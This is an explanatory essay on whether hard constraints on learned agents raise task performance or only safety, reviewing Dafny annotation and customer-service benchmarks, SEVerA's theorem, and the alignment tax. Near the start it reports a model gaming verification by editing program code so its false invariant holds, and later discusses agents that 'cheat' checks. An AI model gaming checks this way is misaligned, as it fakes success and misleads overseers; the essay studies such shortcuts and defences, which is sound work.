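# Do hard constraints make learned agents better at their tasks, or only safer?

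## What a hard constraint on a learned agent is

A hard constraint on a learned agent is a rule that every output or action of the agent must satisfy. A checker enforces the rule regardless of what the underlying model proposes. Most of the agents discussed here are programs built around a large language model that write code, answer questions or operate other software. Others are game players and robots that learn by trial and reward. Developers usually add hard constraints for safety. For example, a customer-service agent must not send a refund to the wrong card, even if the customer insists. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report that agents also completed more tasks under the constraints, and some of the researchers attribute the improvement to the constraints themselves. If they are right, developers need not trade performance for safety, at least where someone can write the rule down.

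One clear example comes from program verification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in tool that tries to prove that a program does what the programmer specified. For programs with loops, the tool usually needs annotations, which are extra lines that supply intermediate facts for the proof without changing the computation. Writing them is slow, so researchers have given the task to language models. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) describes how one model handled a short loop that moves the array elements no larger than a value `p` to the front. The program set a counter with the line `b := a+1`. The model's annotation, `a <= b <= n`, is false when `a` already equals `n`, because `b` then starts at `n+1`. Instead of repairing the annotation, the model changed the line to `b := a`, which made the annotation true of a different program. A legitimate solution keeps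 the original line and uses a weaker annotation that lets `b` reach `n+1` only when `a` equals `n`.

DafnyPro prevents this with a checker that uses Dafny's own parser to strip the annotations from the model's answer, then rejects the answer unless what remains is identical to the original program. This rule blocks the edit to `b := a`, but its effect on the number of real proofs is harder to predict. It may only remove false successes from the count. It may also increase the number of real proofs, if the model finds the weaker annotation once the shortcut fails. Or the model may use up its attempts on edits that the checker rejects, and finish with fewer real proofs.

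### Input conditions, output conditions and the verifier

A specification is the constraint written in formal logic. It usually has two parts: an input condition, which marks out the inputs the program has to handle, and an output condition, which must be true of the result for each of those inputs. Dafny writes them after the words `requires` and `ensures`. For a method that returns the largest number in an array, they could look like this:

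```
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
```

The input condition excludes empty arrays, which have no largest element. The output condition requires that no element exceed `m` and that `m` occur in the array. Without the second requirement, a method that returned the largest element plus one would pass.

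A test runs the method on a few chosen arrays, while a verifier tries to prove that the method meets its specification on all valid inputs. The verifier turns the program and the specification into logical formulas and gives them to an automatic solver. Loops make this difficult because nobody knows in advance how many passes a loop will make. The verifier therefore relies on a loop invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the loop. For `Largest`, the invariant would be that `m` is the largest element examined so far. The verifier checks that the invariant holds before the first pass, that every pass preserves it, and that it yields the output condition when the loop ends. In the altered program above, the model's invariant had failed before the first pass, and the edit to the starting value fixed that.

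A constraint that requires a proof will reject some correct programs, because the solver has a time limit and can fail to prove facts that are obvious to a reader. In one DafnyPro example, all the invariants were correct, but the verifier still needed an extra line stating that an array equals the slice of itself from the beginning to its full length.

### The constrained learning problem

A hard constraint normally sits beside a soft objective, a score to make as high as possible, with no guarantee on any single case. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, a framework for building agents under formal rules, put the two into one problem:

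$$f^* = \arg\max_{f}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x_i \in D} R(x_i, f(x_i)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \forall x:\ \Phi(x) \Rightarrow \Psi(x, f(x))$$

Here $f$ is the agent, a function from inputs to outputs, and $D$ is a set of training examples. $R$ is the reward, a number that rates the agent's output on one example. $\Phi$ is the input condition and $\Psi$ is the output condition. The left half is the soft objective, which is to find the agent with the highest average reward on the training examples. The right half is the hard constraint, which applies to every valid input, including those nobody has collected.

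For the annotation task, $\Phi$ requires the input to be a well-formed Dafny program. $\Psi$ requires the output to be well formed too and to differ from the input only in its annotations. The reward $R$ is 1 if the output verifies and only the annotations have changed, and 0 otherwise. An agent that returns every program unchanged therefore always satisfies the constraint, but it earns a reward only on programs that needed no added annotations.

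A developer can also put the rule into the reward, and in this task $R$ already gives an altered program no reward. But that only discourages cheating on the examples in $D$. In the larger of SEVerA's two Dafny experiments, $D$ held 50 programs and the test set held 710. A good average on the 50 doesn't guarantee anything about any single program in the test set.

The same rule can serve as a soft objective or as a hard constraint. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses rules about the order in which an agent calls its tools, for example that a citation must eventually follow every search. As a soft objective, the rules produce a training score equal to the weighted fraction of rules that the run did not break, so a run that breaks one of ten equally weighted rules still earns 0.9. As a gate, the rules stop a forbidden call before it runs. One of the gates in AgentLTL, "block-and-warn",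 lets the call through if the agent repeats it with the same arguments, so it is a warning rather than a hard constraint.

The formula alone gives no reason to expect better performance, because the agents that obey the rule are a subset of all agents, and the best score within a subset cannot beat the best score overall. But no practical search finds the best agent. The search in SEVerA ran for ten rounds and scored its candidates on a small training set, but the winner has to perform well on new inputs. A constraint can therefore help if it changes which candidate wins, or if it makes the training score a better guide to later performance.

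### Where a constraint can act

A hard constraint can apply as early as the single token, the word or fragment of a word that a language model produces at each step. Constrained decoding blocks tokens that would break the rule, so that a model writing a formula, for example, never closes a bracket it has not opened. The method needs the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens, which commercial providers generally do not share.

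A checker can also run on the finished output. In rejection sampling, the system draws outputs from the model until one passes. If every sample fails, the system runs a fallback, which is a simple program proved in advance to obey the rule. The fallback's output may be of little use. For the annotation task, it can be the original program. A guarded call combines a model call with rejection sampling and a fallback, so its result always meets its specification.

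Agents that act in the world need a check on each action. A tool call is an agent's request to another piece of software, such as a customer database, and a checker can examine the request before it goes out. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for a shop's agent, which may open an order only if an earlier call has identified the customer and the order belongs to that customer. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from reward, a component that removes or replaces forbidden actions before the agent takes them is called a shield. Some rules can't be enforced one action at a time. Nobody can tell halfway through a run whether the agent will eventually close every file it has opened, so Elkoussy and Perez check such rules after the run, which can record a breach but not prevent it.

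The broadest hard constraints cover the agent's whole program. In some systems, a language model called the planner writes the program that decides which models and tools to call and in what order. Before the program runs, a verifier can prove that it meets the specification. Analyzing the billions of parameters inside a language model is infeasible, so the proof relies only on the guarantee that each guarded call's output meets that call's own specification.

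### Conformance, raw completion and compliant success

Whether a constraint improves an agent depends on what we measure. Suppose a shop gives an agent ten customer requests and requires it to identify the customer before opening an order.

| | Rule kept | Rule broken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Task not completed | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Conformance is the share of runs in which the agent broke no rule (here, six in ten). Raw completion is the share of tasks the agent completed, whether or not it broke a rule (eight in ten). Compliant success is the share of tasks it completed without breaking a rule (five in ten).

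Now the shop installs a checker that blocks every breach. Conformance rises to ten in ten, and raw completion now equals compliant success. If the three improper completions simply fail, both measures are five, and the checker has only removed the breaches. If the agent finds a permitted route for two of them, both are seven. A paper that compares compliant success before and after will then report a gain of two tasks, while a paper that compares raw completion will report a loss of one, and both will be correct. Only a result above eight would prove that the agent now finishes a request it could not finish before, with or without a breach.

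Papers use different names for these quantities. Kamath and colleagues call compliant success "utility". *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls it the "safe success rate" and uses it as the main measure. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, 2026) splits overall success into a safe and an unsafe part. Compliant success can be much lower than overall success. In *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), three web-browsing agents completed an average of 24.3% of their tasks, but only 15.0% while following the policies that applied to them. Their compliant success was 18.2% on tasks with a single policy and 7.1% on tasks with five or more.

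A correct final answer can hide how the agent reached it. Elkoussy and Perez describe two runs in which an agent answers the same question about a codebase. In one run it searches the files and reads the relevant one, and in the other it gives the identical answer from memory. Both runs pass a test that checks only the answer, although answering from memory will produce an error as soon as someone changes the code.

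### DafnyBench and τ²-bench

Much of the evidence on language-model agents comes from two benchmarks. The first, *DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues, 2024), consists of 782 Dafny programs, most of them from public code on GitHub, with the `assert` and `invariant` lines that help the verifier removed. The model has to put back enough annotations for the program to verify, without being shown where the old ones were. It must also keep the input and output conditions and avoid the commands that switch verification off. These criteria do not cover the executable lines. Only the prompt does, by telling the model never to modify the lines it was given, and a model can ignore that instruction. Dafny proves 26.9% of the programs without any of the removed annotations, so an agent that did nothing would have perfect conformance and a compliant success of 26.9%.

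*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on customer service. The agent talks to a customer played by a second language model, and uses tools to look up and change records while following a written company policy. There are 115 retail, 50 airline and 114 telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the customer also has tools, such as a switch for the phone's airplane mode. Depending on the task, success means that the records end in the right state, the customer received the right information, or the fault is gone. Looking up an order doesn't change the records, so a check on the final records can't detect that the agent did it too early. Studies of constraints therefore need a separate check on the tool calls.

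Small differences on this benchmark deserve caution, since a single airline task changes the airline score by two percentage points. Barres and colleagues also had annotators read sample conversations, and found that the simulated customer had made the task impossible in 13% of the airline conversations and 12% of the retail ones.

### Three views

Banerjee and colleagues argue in SEVerA that hard constraints guide the search by ruling out bad candidates, which leaves more effort for better ones. The opposing view is that constraints lower quality, because each blocked action removes a way to finish the task and each check takes time. Sah calls this the "verifier tax". A third view is that the gains are real but come from things introduced along with the constraint, such as extra attempts, error messages after each rejection, or a fuller description of the task.

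## The view that constraints steer search toward better solutions

SEVerA, by Banerjee and colleagues, makes the most developed case for this view. It appeared in March 2026 and had been revised by October, and both versions conclude that constraints "prune the search space of candidate programs and steer synthesis toward higher-quality agents". Pruning means discarding candidates that break the rule, while steering means influencing what the planner proposes. Either can happen without the other, since a checker could silently delete bad programs without affecting the planner's proposals, and a rule in the planner's prompt could change those proposals even if the checker never rejected anything. The abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, lists pruning and steering as two effects, whereas the October abstract describes constraints as steering the search "by pruning bad candidate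 programs".

### How SEVerA builds an agent

SEVerA starts from a specification, a reward, a small set of training examples and a library of components. The library contains language models and ordinary functions, such as Dafny's parser and verifier. Each ordinary function comes with a formal statement of what it returns. For every task, the planner writes the agent in a restricted version of Dafny so that Dafny's verifier can check the agent itself. The planner's prompt includes two or three solved examples and the output condition, which appears under the heading "CRITICAL POSTCONDITION".

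The agent can call a model only through guarded calls, which the planner designs first. For each one, the planner chooses a model, states a local rule that the model's output must satisfy, and writes a small program that assembles the prompt. It also writes a fallback, and the verifier must prove that the fallback always satisfies the local rule.

Next, the planner builds the agent's program from guarded calls and ordinary functions. The verifier tries to prove that the program terminates and meets the specification. If the proof fails, the planner receives the error and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

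Once a program has passed, SEVerA tunes the models inside it. The reward has one part for solving the task and another for producing outputs that satisfy the local rule. Banerjee and colleagues skipped this stage for the Dafny experiments because they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had no access to its weights. They also skipped it for τ²-bench because the conversations were too long to train on at a reasonable cost.

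SEVerA adds the finished agent to a pool and runs the pool's best agent on the training examples. The planner then writes a short diagnosis and a suggested fix for each failure, and these notes go into the prompt for the next round. When the budget runs out, SEVerA returns the agent in the pool with the highest training reward.

### Why retraining can't break the guarantee

A guarded call works like this:

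```
guarded_call(x):
    feedback = ""
    repeat up to 5 times:
        y = extract_answer(model(make_prompt(x, feedback)))
        if rule_holds(x, y):
            return y
        feedback = the parts of the rule that y broke
    return fallback(x, y)
```

The `feedback` line is the violation feedback, a message that identifies which part of the rule the model's rejected output broke. It is new in the October version. The guarded call that Banerjee and colleagues described in March repeated the same prompt each time. The fallback depends on the task. If the output must be a number between two bounds, the fallback moves the last rejected number to the nearest bound. For math word problems it returns "0", and in customer service it transfers the customer to a human.

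Every output of this function has either passed the check or come from the fallback, which the verifier has proved correct for every input. This is true whatever the model's parameters are, so retraining can change how often the model passes the check and how good its answers are, but every output will still obey the rule. The guarantee for the whole agent also still holds after retraining, because its proof relies only on the local rules.

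The proof assumes that the formal statements about the library functions are true and that the agent is translated faithfully from Dafny into Python, which SEVerA uses to run it. A program must also be able to evaluate the local rule on any output, so the October version excludes rules containing "for all" or "there exists". The March version allowed these rules and passed them to a solver with a time limit, which could reject valid outputs.

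The guard checks only the extracted answer, so the model can reason at any length before it answers. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, with ideal parameters, a guarded model can still compute anything that an unguarded one can. Real models fall short of this ideal, and a call that always ended in the fallback would be safe but nearly useless, so the tuning stage also rewards outputs that satisfy the local rule. An untuned agent solved 25 of 47 grade-school word problems. Training on the rule alone raised this to 26, training on correct answers alone to 29, and training on both to 31. Training on the rule therefore added one or two correct answers.

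### Fewer tries on bad candidates

The simplest argument for pruning is that it saves computation. SEVerA's agent used about 461,000 tokens per retail conversation on τ²-bench, so at that rate scoring one candidate on the 15 training conversations takes about 7 million tokens. The verifier needs only the program text and calls no model, so the system avoids using those tokens on each candidate the verifier rejects.

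Program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from specifications, has long relied on this idea. *ChopChop* (2025), a framework for enforcing rules on programs while a language model writes them, calls pruning "the canonical strategy" of the field. *Modelling Program Spaces in Program Synthesis with Constraints* (2025) listed every program up to a certain size in four small languages, and the search took between 2.5 and 3,000 times as long without constraints. The speedup came from applying the constraints during construction, so that the search never built most of the invalid programs. Building every program first and checking it afterwards took longer than searching with no constraints at all. SEVerA also checks finished drafts, so it saves no work on writing them, only on the tuning and scoring that would have followed.

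To see how much this saving helps, suppose that 5 of every 100 drafts are good, that scoring reliably identifies a good one, and that the budget allows ten drafts to be scored. If a share $g$ of the scored drafts is good, the chance of finding at least one good draft is $1-(1-g)^{10}$. The table gives this chance for several checks, assuming the checks themselves use none of the budget.

| What the check removes from 100 drafts | Drafts left | Good drafts left | Chance of finding a good one in ten |
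|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 5 | 40% |
| 60 bad drafts | 40 | 5 | 74% |
| 60 bad and 3 good drafts | 37 | 2 | 43% |
| 60 bad and 4 good drafts | 36 | 1 | 25% |

So a check can throw away more than half of the good drafts and still help a little. If it throws away four fifths of them, the search does worse than it would without the check.

The general rule follows from counting. Let $t$ be the share of good drafts that pass the check, and $s$ the share of all drafts that pass. Out of $N$ drafts, $sN$ pass, and $gtN$ of those are good. The share of good drafts among those that pass is therefore

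$$g' = \frac{g\,t}{s}$$

This is greater than $g$ exactly when $t > s$, so pruning helps when good candidates pass the check more often than candidates in general. Knowing how many candidates the check removes, or how bad most of them are, isn't enough to tell whether pruning helps. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the same ratio for the share of correct answers among those an imperfect checker accepts.

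The rule changes if the check isn't free. Say that a draft costs $w$ to write, $v$ to check and $e$ to score. Without the check, each draft costs $w+e$ and is good with probability $g$. With the check, each draft costs $w+v$ plus, for the share $s$ that pass, the scoring cost $e$, and it yields a good scored candidate with probability $gt$. For a given total cost, the check increases the expected number of good candidates only if

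$$t\,(w+e) > w + v + s\,e$$

Suppose that 40% of drafts pass and that checking them takes no compute. If scoring a draft takes ten times as much compute as writing it, pruning helps when more than 45% of the good drafts pass. If scoring and writing take the same amount, more than 70% of the good drafts must pass for pruning to help. If scoring takes no compute, pruning can't help.

The same arithmetic applies to single answers from a guarded call. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are correct, 10% break the rule, and none do both. If the system keeps sampling until an answer passes, 70 out of every 90 accepted answers will be correct, or 78%. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) calls this kind of improvement, with no limit on the number of samples, the "verifier gain".

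These calculations are optimistic because they assume that every try is independent and has the same odds of success. In one of Iyengar's examples, a small language model solved math problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Similarly, if a planner never writes a good agent for some task, removing its bad ones won't produce one.

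Wrongly rejecting good work also does more damage when the search checks it repeatedly. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) analyzes searches that build a solution in steps and turn back when a verifier classifies the current path as a dead end. If each check wrongly rejects a good path with probability $\alpha$, the path survives $m$ checks with probability $(1-\alpha)^m$. At an error rate of 5%, only 36% of good paths survive 20 checks. Failing to spot a dead end only makes the search take longer. SEVerA's verifier checks each draft once, after it is complete, so a good draft faces the risk of wrongful rejection only once. The verifier may still reject a good agent if the proof times out.

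Banerjee and colleagues report neither $t$ nor $s$ for the planner's drafts, and measuring them would have required scoring the rejected drafts as well. They infer from indirect evidence that the main benefit is pruning. The fallback supplied the final output in 2.1% to 21.6% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and SEVerA kept most of its lead over the best competing system when they left those cases out. This shows that the fallback accounts for little of the gain, but the rest could also come from the retries, the violation feedback or the planner's knowledge of the rule.

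### Removing shortcuts

A constraint can also change which candidate wins. Suppose one agent finds honest annotations for 70 out of 100 Dafny programs. A second agent finds them for 65 and makes another 10 programs verify by altering the code. If the score counts every program that verifies, the second agent wins by 75 to 70. A rule against altering the code disqualifies it, so the first agent wins instead, and the winner's honest proofs rise from 65 to 70 although neither agent has improved. Banerjee and colleagues have this kind of effect in mind when they write that "making shortcuts infeasible forces synthesis toward higher-quality strategies".

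A better score would have led to the same winner. SEVerA's own Dafny reward is such a score, so the shortcut has no advantage on the training examples. A proof still has an advantage when those examples are few. The airline experiment used ten training conversations, and an agent that breaks a rule in one conversation out of ten has a 35% chance of breaking it in none of them. The reward would then not reflect the violations, but the verifier would still reject the agent. Rejecting it improves the task score only if breaking the rule also leads to failed tasks.

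### Turning errors into targets

A rejected output can reveal what went wrong, and a system can work on that fault directly. Banerjee and colleagues argue that a local rule "turns a failure mode into a synthesis objective". As evidence, they point to the agents that the planner wrote. The Dafny agent has separate guarded calls for the first attempt, for repairing forbidden edits and for repairing failed proofs. The prompt for failed proofs varies with the error message. After a timeout, for example, it includes advice to break the proof into smaller steps. The customer-service agent has a component that responds to policy violations by naming the missing prerequisite, such as looking up a reservation before changing it.

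The example agents printed in the paper don't quite support this account. In the Dafny agent, every guarded call guarantees an unaltered program, since either the output passed the check or the fallback returned the original. The agent then runs the same check again and calls the component for forbidden edits only if that check fails. The second check can't fail, so the component never runs. The component for failed proofs does run, but a failed proof is a failure on the soft objective and doesn't break any rule.

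The other two example agents have the same flaw. The word-problem agent has three components for repairing badly formed expressions, and the customer-service agent has the component for policy violations. None of the four can run, because the first guarded call already rules out the errors they are meant to repair. In these agents, only the violation feedback inside the guarded call can direct the search toward fixing a broken rule. That feedback could plausibly improve the agents, but using it doesn't require any proof about the whole program.

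### Adding knowledge that the examples lack

Some rules contain information about the solution. Banerjee and colleagues illustrate this with a task of fitting a formula to noisy training examples. The hidden formula is $\sqrt{1.23x}$ for positive $x$. The rule consists of two facts that the developer knows in advance: the formula's value is at least $x^{0.8}$ when $x$ is at most 1, and at least $\sqrt{x}$ when $x$ is at least 1.

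In one draft, the planner proposed a straight line, $ax+b$, with both parameters between 0 and 1, and the verifier rejected it. Another draft proposed $ax^d$, with $a$ between 1 and 1.5 and $d$ between 0.5 and 0.8. The verifier accepted it, and tuning then found $a=1.11$ and $d=0.503$, which is almost exactly the hidden formula. The limits on $d$ are the two exponents in the rule (a square root is a power of 0.5), so the planner had apparently taken the form of its answer from the constraint.

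Banerjee and colleagues present the rejected line as an example of strict constraints eliminating a poor candidate. But the rule permits some straight lines, including $x+1$, which satisfies both bounds and fits the measurements badly. The verifier rejected the draft because some settings of its parameters, such as $a=b=0$, would break the rule. In this example, the rule helped the search more by providing information than by filtering out poor candidates.

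How much a rule can steer the search toward better solutions depends on its content. Bounds on an unknown formula narrow the possible answers, and with noisy data they can also keep the search from fitting the noise. A shop policy that requires the agent to identify the customer first supplies a step of the correct procedure. The rule against altering a Dafny program doesn't indicate which invariant a loop needs, so any improvement on that task must have another cause.

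### What the theorem proves

Banerjee and colleagues also support their view with a proof. Their Theorem 5.9 makes three assumptions:

1. For every valid input, any output that obeys the rule earns strictly more reward than any output that breaks it.
2. The rule contains no "for all" or "there exists", so a program can evaluate it on a given input and output.
3. Some program that uses no model always meets the specification and can serve as the fallback.

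Under these assumptions, for any model, parameters and prompt, there is an agent that meets the specification on all valid inputs and earns at least as much total reward on the training examples as the bare model. If the bare model violates the specification on even one training example, the agent earns more.

The proof builds this agent by putting the model inside a single guarded call, with the specification as the local rule. If the model's output obeys the rule, the agent returns it and earns the same reward as the model. Otherwise the agent returns the fallback's output, which obeys the rule and therefore earns more than the model's output, by the first assumption. Summing the rewards over all the training examples gives the result.

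The theorem depends on its first assumption, which Banerjee and colleagues wrote in the March version holds for "any reasonable loss function in constrained settings". It doesn't hold for their own Dafny task, although they state in the October appendix that this task meets the theorem's conditions. An altered program breaks the rule and earns 0, but an unaltered program that fails to verify obeys the rule and also earns 0, so the strict inequality that the assumption requires doesn't hold.

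The weaker half of the theorem still holds, because an output that obeys the rule never scores lower than one that breaks it. The guarded agent therefore does at least as well as the model alone, but not necessarily better. Suppose a model verifies 70 of 100 programs without altering them, alters 10 and fails on 20. Replacing the 10 altered programs with the originals leaves the score at 70, unless some originals verify without annotations.

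None of the other three tasks satisfies the assumption either:

- **Word problems:** a badly formed expression earns nothing, and so does a well-formed wrong answer. The guarded agent is again no worse, but not necessarily better.
- **Formula fitting:** the reward measures only the distance from the data. At $x=1$ the hidden formula equals about 1.11 and the rule requires at least 1. A prediction of 0.99 breaks the rule and is nearly right, while a prediction of 5 obeys the rule and is far off.
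- **Customer service:** the measure is whether the agent resolved the request. A run that breaks a policy can still resolve it, while a transfer to a human may not. Enforcing the rule could therefore lower the score, and even the "no worse" half of the theorem fails.

A developer could restore the assumption by giving each violation a reward of −1. The guarded agent in the Dafny example would then gain 10 points for its 10 restored programs without proving any more programs correct. The theorem would guarantee an improvement partly because the reward now counts conformance.

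A companion result, Theorem 5.10, drops the first assumption and gives a lower bound on the agent's reward that rises as training succeeds. The bound is based on the logarithm of the reward, averaged over the training examples. If the reward can only be 0 or 1, a single failed example makes the bound nearly zero.

Even where Theorem 5.9 applies, it shows only that a good agent exists. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledged in March that the planner "may not propose the right candidate within the search budget". The agent in the proof is also simple enough for a developer to write by hand, without a search. And the theorem compares it with one bare model call, whereas the claim about steering concerns searches with and without constraints on the same budget. Banerjee and colleagues also ran SEVerA without constraints, and the full system scored higher on both the Dafny and the τ²-bench tasks.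 On τ²-bench, however, the planner in the unconstrained version was not given the policy specification, so the comparison combines the effect of enforcing the policy with the effect of giving it to the planner.

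## The view that constraints cost quality

The opposing view starts from the subset argument that came up with the constrained learning problem. Let $F$ be all the agents that a search could return, $C$ the agents in $F$ that obey the rule, and $S(f)$ the score of agent $f$. Then

$$\max_{f \in C} S(f)\ \le\ \max_{f \in F} S(f)$$

because the best agent in $C$ is also a member of $F$. The two sides are equal only if some agent with the top score obeys the rule. Otherwise, the rule costs the difference.

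Suppose a shop requires its agent to identify the customer before opening an order, and a search can choose among three agents:

| Agent | Obeys the rule | Training tasks completed | New requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 80% | 65% |
| B | Yes | 75% | 73% |
| C | No | 30% | 30% |

A search that scores all three on the training tasks returns A, which scores 80%. The rule allows only B, which scores 75%, so applying the rule lowers the score by five percentage points.

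### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality compares the best agents that exist, on the score that the search measures, but real searches often miss the best agent. If the budget allows only one agent to be scored, and the search picks it at random, the average result is 62% without the rule and 75% with it, because the rule removes C as well as A. This advantage disappears with a stronger search, such as one that can score two agents, which averages 78% without the rule. It also disappears if the planner seldom proposes anything as bad as C.

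Real searches also score agents on different tasks from the ones the agents will later do. On new requests, B beats A by eight points, so here the rule improves the result even though the search scored every agent. A longer search wouldn't reveal this and could make the problem worse, because trying more agents makes it more likely that one scores well by chance. An agent that resolves half of all requests has a 5% chance of resolving at least eight of ten training conversations. The chance that at least one agent does so is 43% among ten such agents and 94% among fifty.

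A better score closes this gap. With enough training conversations, the search would pick B without any rule, and the rule would add nothing. If A completed 80% of new requests too, the rule would lower the completion rate by seven points, and no improvement in searching or scoring would recover them. The reply to the inequality therefore gets weaker as planners improve and training sets grow.

For some scores, though, the rule causes no loss even in principle. Under SEVerA's Dafny reward, an output that obeys the rule never scores lower than one that breaks it, so the two sides of the inequality are equal. The same isn't guaranteed for raw completion in customer service.

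### Good programs that the verifier rejects

A system that requires a proof searches an even smaller set than $C$, because it also rejects compliant agents whose proofs time out. Banerjee and colleagues got no verified program for 2 of the 35 formula-fitting tasks. These failures may have come from timeouts or from a planner that never proposed a compliant program. Two competing systems without the check broke the rule in 11 to 22 of the 35 tasks.

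Some proof methods also exclude programs for reasons unrelated to the rule. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that verifies an agent's plan in advance and then checks each tool call. Its verifier rejects any plan that loops back to an earlier step, so it would reject a plan to keep searching for flights until one has enough seats, even if that plan obeyed every airline rule. When the planner runs out of retries, Soteria goes ahead with a partly verified plan and relies on the checks of individual calls. The agent can then continue the task, but without a full proof in advance.

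Banerjee and colleagues observe that many programs satisfy the specification but earn very little reward, which makes them "safe but ineffective for the target task". For example, their own fallbacks, used alone, solved between 0% and 5.4% of the tasks on four benchmarks. They solved 29.3% on DafnyBench, where some programs need no added annotations.

A constraint can reduce the share of good programs if useless ones pass it more often. The existence of useless programs is not itself an argument against constraints, since they exist without constraints too. Suppose that 10 of 100 drafts are good, 30 do nothing useful and 60 fall in between. The verifier proves safe 4 of the good drafts, all 30 of the useless ones and 26 of the rest. Good drafts then make up 4 of the 60 survivors, or 7%, down from 10%. Such a drop is plausible wherever good agents are long and complicated, since an agent that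 does nothing is usually the easiest to prove safe.

Constraints may also lower quality even when many good outputs satisfy them. A search may need to pass through drafts that break the rules to reach a good one that follows them, and blocking individual tokens can distort what a model writes.

### Blocked agents with no way forward

He and colleagues write that blocking an unsafe action can leave the agent "stranded with no principled way to recover". This could happen under one of the airline rules they formalized, which lets an agent add checked bags to a reservation but not remove them. If an agent adds two bags when the customer wanted one, the checker allows the call because it breaks no rule. The checker then blocks the correction, and no permitted sequence of calls leads to the right result.

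Most blocks are less final. If the agent has only skipped a step, such as looking up the reservation, it can do that step and try again. How much a block hurts performance therefore depends on what the system lets the agent do next. Elkoussy and Perez tested this with seven models on twelve types of workflow requiring 2 to 50 tool calls. Four of the models did worst in the setting where the system ended the run after three violations of the same rule. Elkoussy and Perez attribute this to the agents losing the chance to recover.

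The block-and-warn gate, which lets the run continue, improved compliance for five of the seven models and raised accuracy by about two percentage points on average. The weakest models gained most, while two strong ones got slightly worse. The gate lets a blocked call through if the agent repeats it, but agents rarely did, so most must have changed course after the warning. The main damage apparently came from ending the run rather than blocking the call.

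### Time, money and rule-writing

Banerjee and colleagues report these average times per task, in seconds:

| Benchmark | Bare model | SEVerA without constraints | SEVerA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 9.8 | 15.7 | 18.2 |
| DafnyBench | 10.3 | 18.4 | 25.6 |
| τ²-Bench retail | 146.6 | 238.3 | 212.4 |
| τ²-Bench airline | 184.8 | 268.4 | 241.1 |

SEVerA takes 1.9 times as long as the bare model on HumanEvalDafny, the smaller of the two Dafny benchmarks, and 2.5 times as long on DafnyBench. Much of that delay comes from calling the model several times, which the unconstrained agent also does. Adding the constraints accounts for 2.5 of the 8.4 extra seconds on HumanEvalDafny and 7.2 of the 15.3 on DafnyBench. In customer service, the constrained agent was faster than the unconstrained one. But the two agents are different programs, so these differences don't isolate the time spent on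 checking.

Soteria's main expense is planning, because it writes a new plan at each turn of a conversation. With Claude Opus 4.6, an airline task cost $0.80, compared with $0.32 without enforcement. With the three other models that He and colleagues tested, enforcement multiplied the cost by between 1.7 and 6.7.

The comparison changes if the shop or airline pays only for tasks completed within the rules. On the airline tasks, the cost per task divided by the rate of compliant success is $0.90 with Soteria and $0.61 without it. On the retail tasks, it is $0.71 with Soteria and $0.80 without it. These figures don't account for the fact that an unconstrained agent could spend the extra money on more attempts.

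Soteria was cheaper per task on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long computer tasks that each need only one plan. With Claude Opus 4.6, the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43. The plan helped reduce wasted steps, according to He and colleagues. But raw completion also fell, from 30.2% to 18.6%, so some of the saving may come from work the agent didn't do.

Someone also has to write the rules. For Soteria, a language model drafted them from the policy documents, and the researchers checked the drafts against the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours for each benchmark and produced 24 rules for the airline, 33 for the shop and 41 for Toolathlon. The researchers had to correct some rules and add others later, when they audited the results. A developer can reuse the rules for every task in the same domain, so the work per task is small for a busy airline and large for a one-time job.

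### The alignment tax

AI safety researchers use the general term *alignment tax* for such losses. A wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, defines it as the extra cost of making an AI system aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. An aligned system is, roughly, one that acts as people intend. The tax can be more developer time, more computing power or worse performance. In the best case, "No Tax", aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance, so developers have no reason to deploy an unaligned one. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the study of this tax to a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues.

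Berg, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2024), in *the case for a negative alignment tax*, argued that the tax could be negative, meaning that the properties that make a system aligned also make it more capable. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Companies adopted it widely, and it made models less toxic and more useful. Berg and colleagues accept that trade-offs remain, but argue that some techniques can "shift the entire tradeoff curve".

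Readers of the post raised two objections that also apply to hard constraints. One reader pointed out that raters reward helpful answers as well as harmless ones, and doubted that a model would be less capable if they rewarded only helpfulness. The gain in capability may then come entirely from training for helpfulness, and training for harmlessness may still reduce it. A similar question arises whenever a developer adds a constraint together with other improvements.

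The other objection is that an agent will do worse at its first goal if it must also serve a second, which restates the inequality. Berg and colleagues replied that developers could make the second goal part of the agent's objective. But this changes how the agent is scored, and the inequality compares agents scored in the same way.

### Rules trained into the model

Most measurements of the tax concern safety training, which changes a model's parameters so that it refuses harmful requests. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, trained a reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering, on 1,000 examples of harmful questions with safe responses. They tried two versions of the examples and measured accuracy on three mathematics and science benchmarks:

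| Model | Harmful answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| Trained on long reasoning | 30.8% | 56.3% |
| Trained on short, fixed reasoning | 0.8% | 32.5% |

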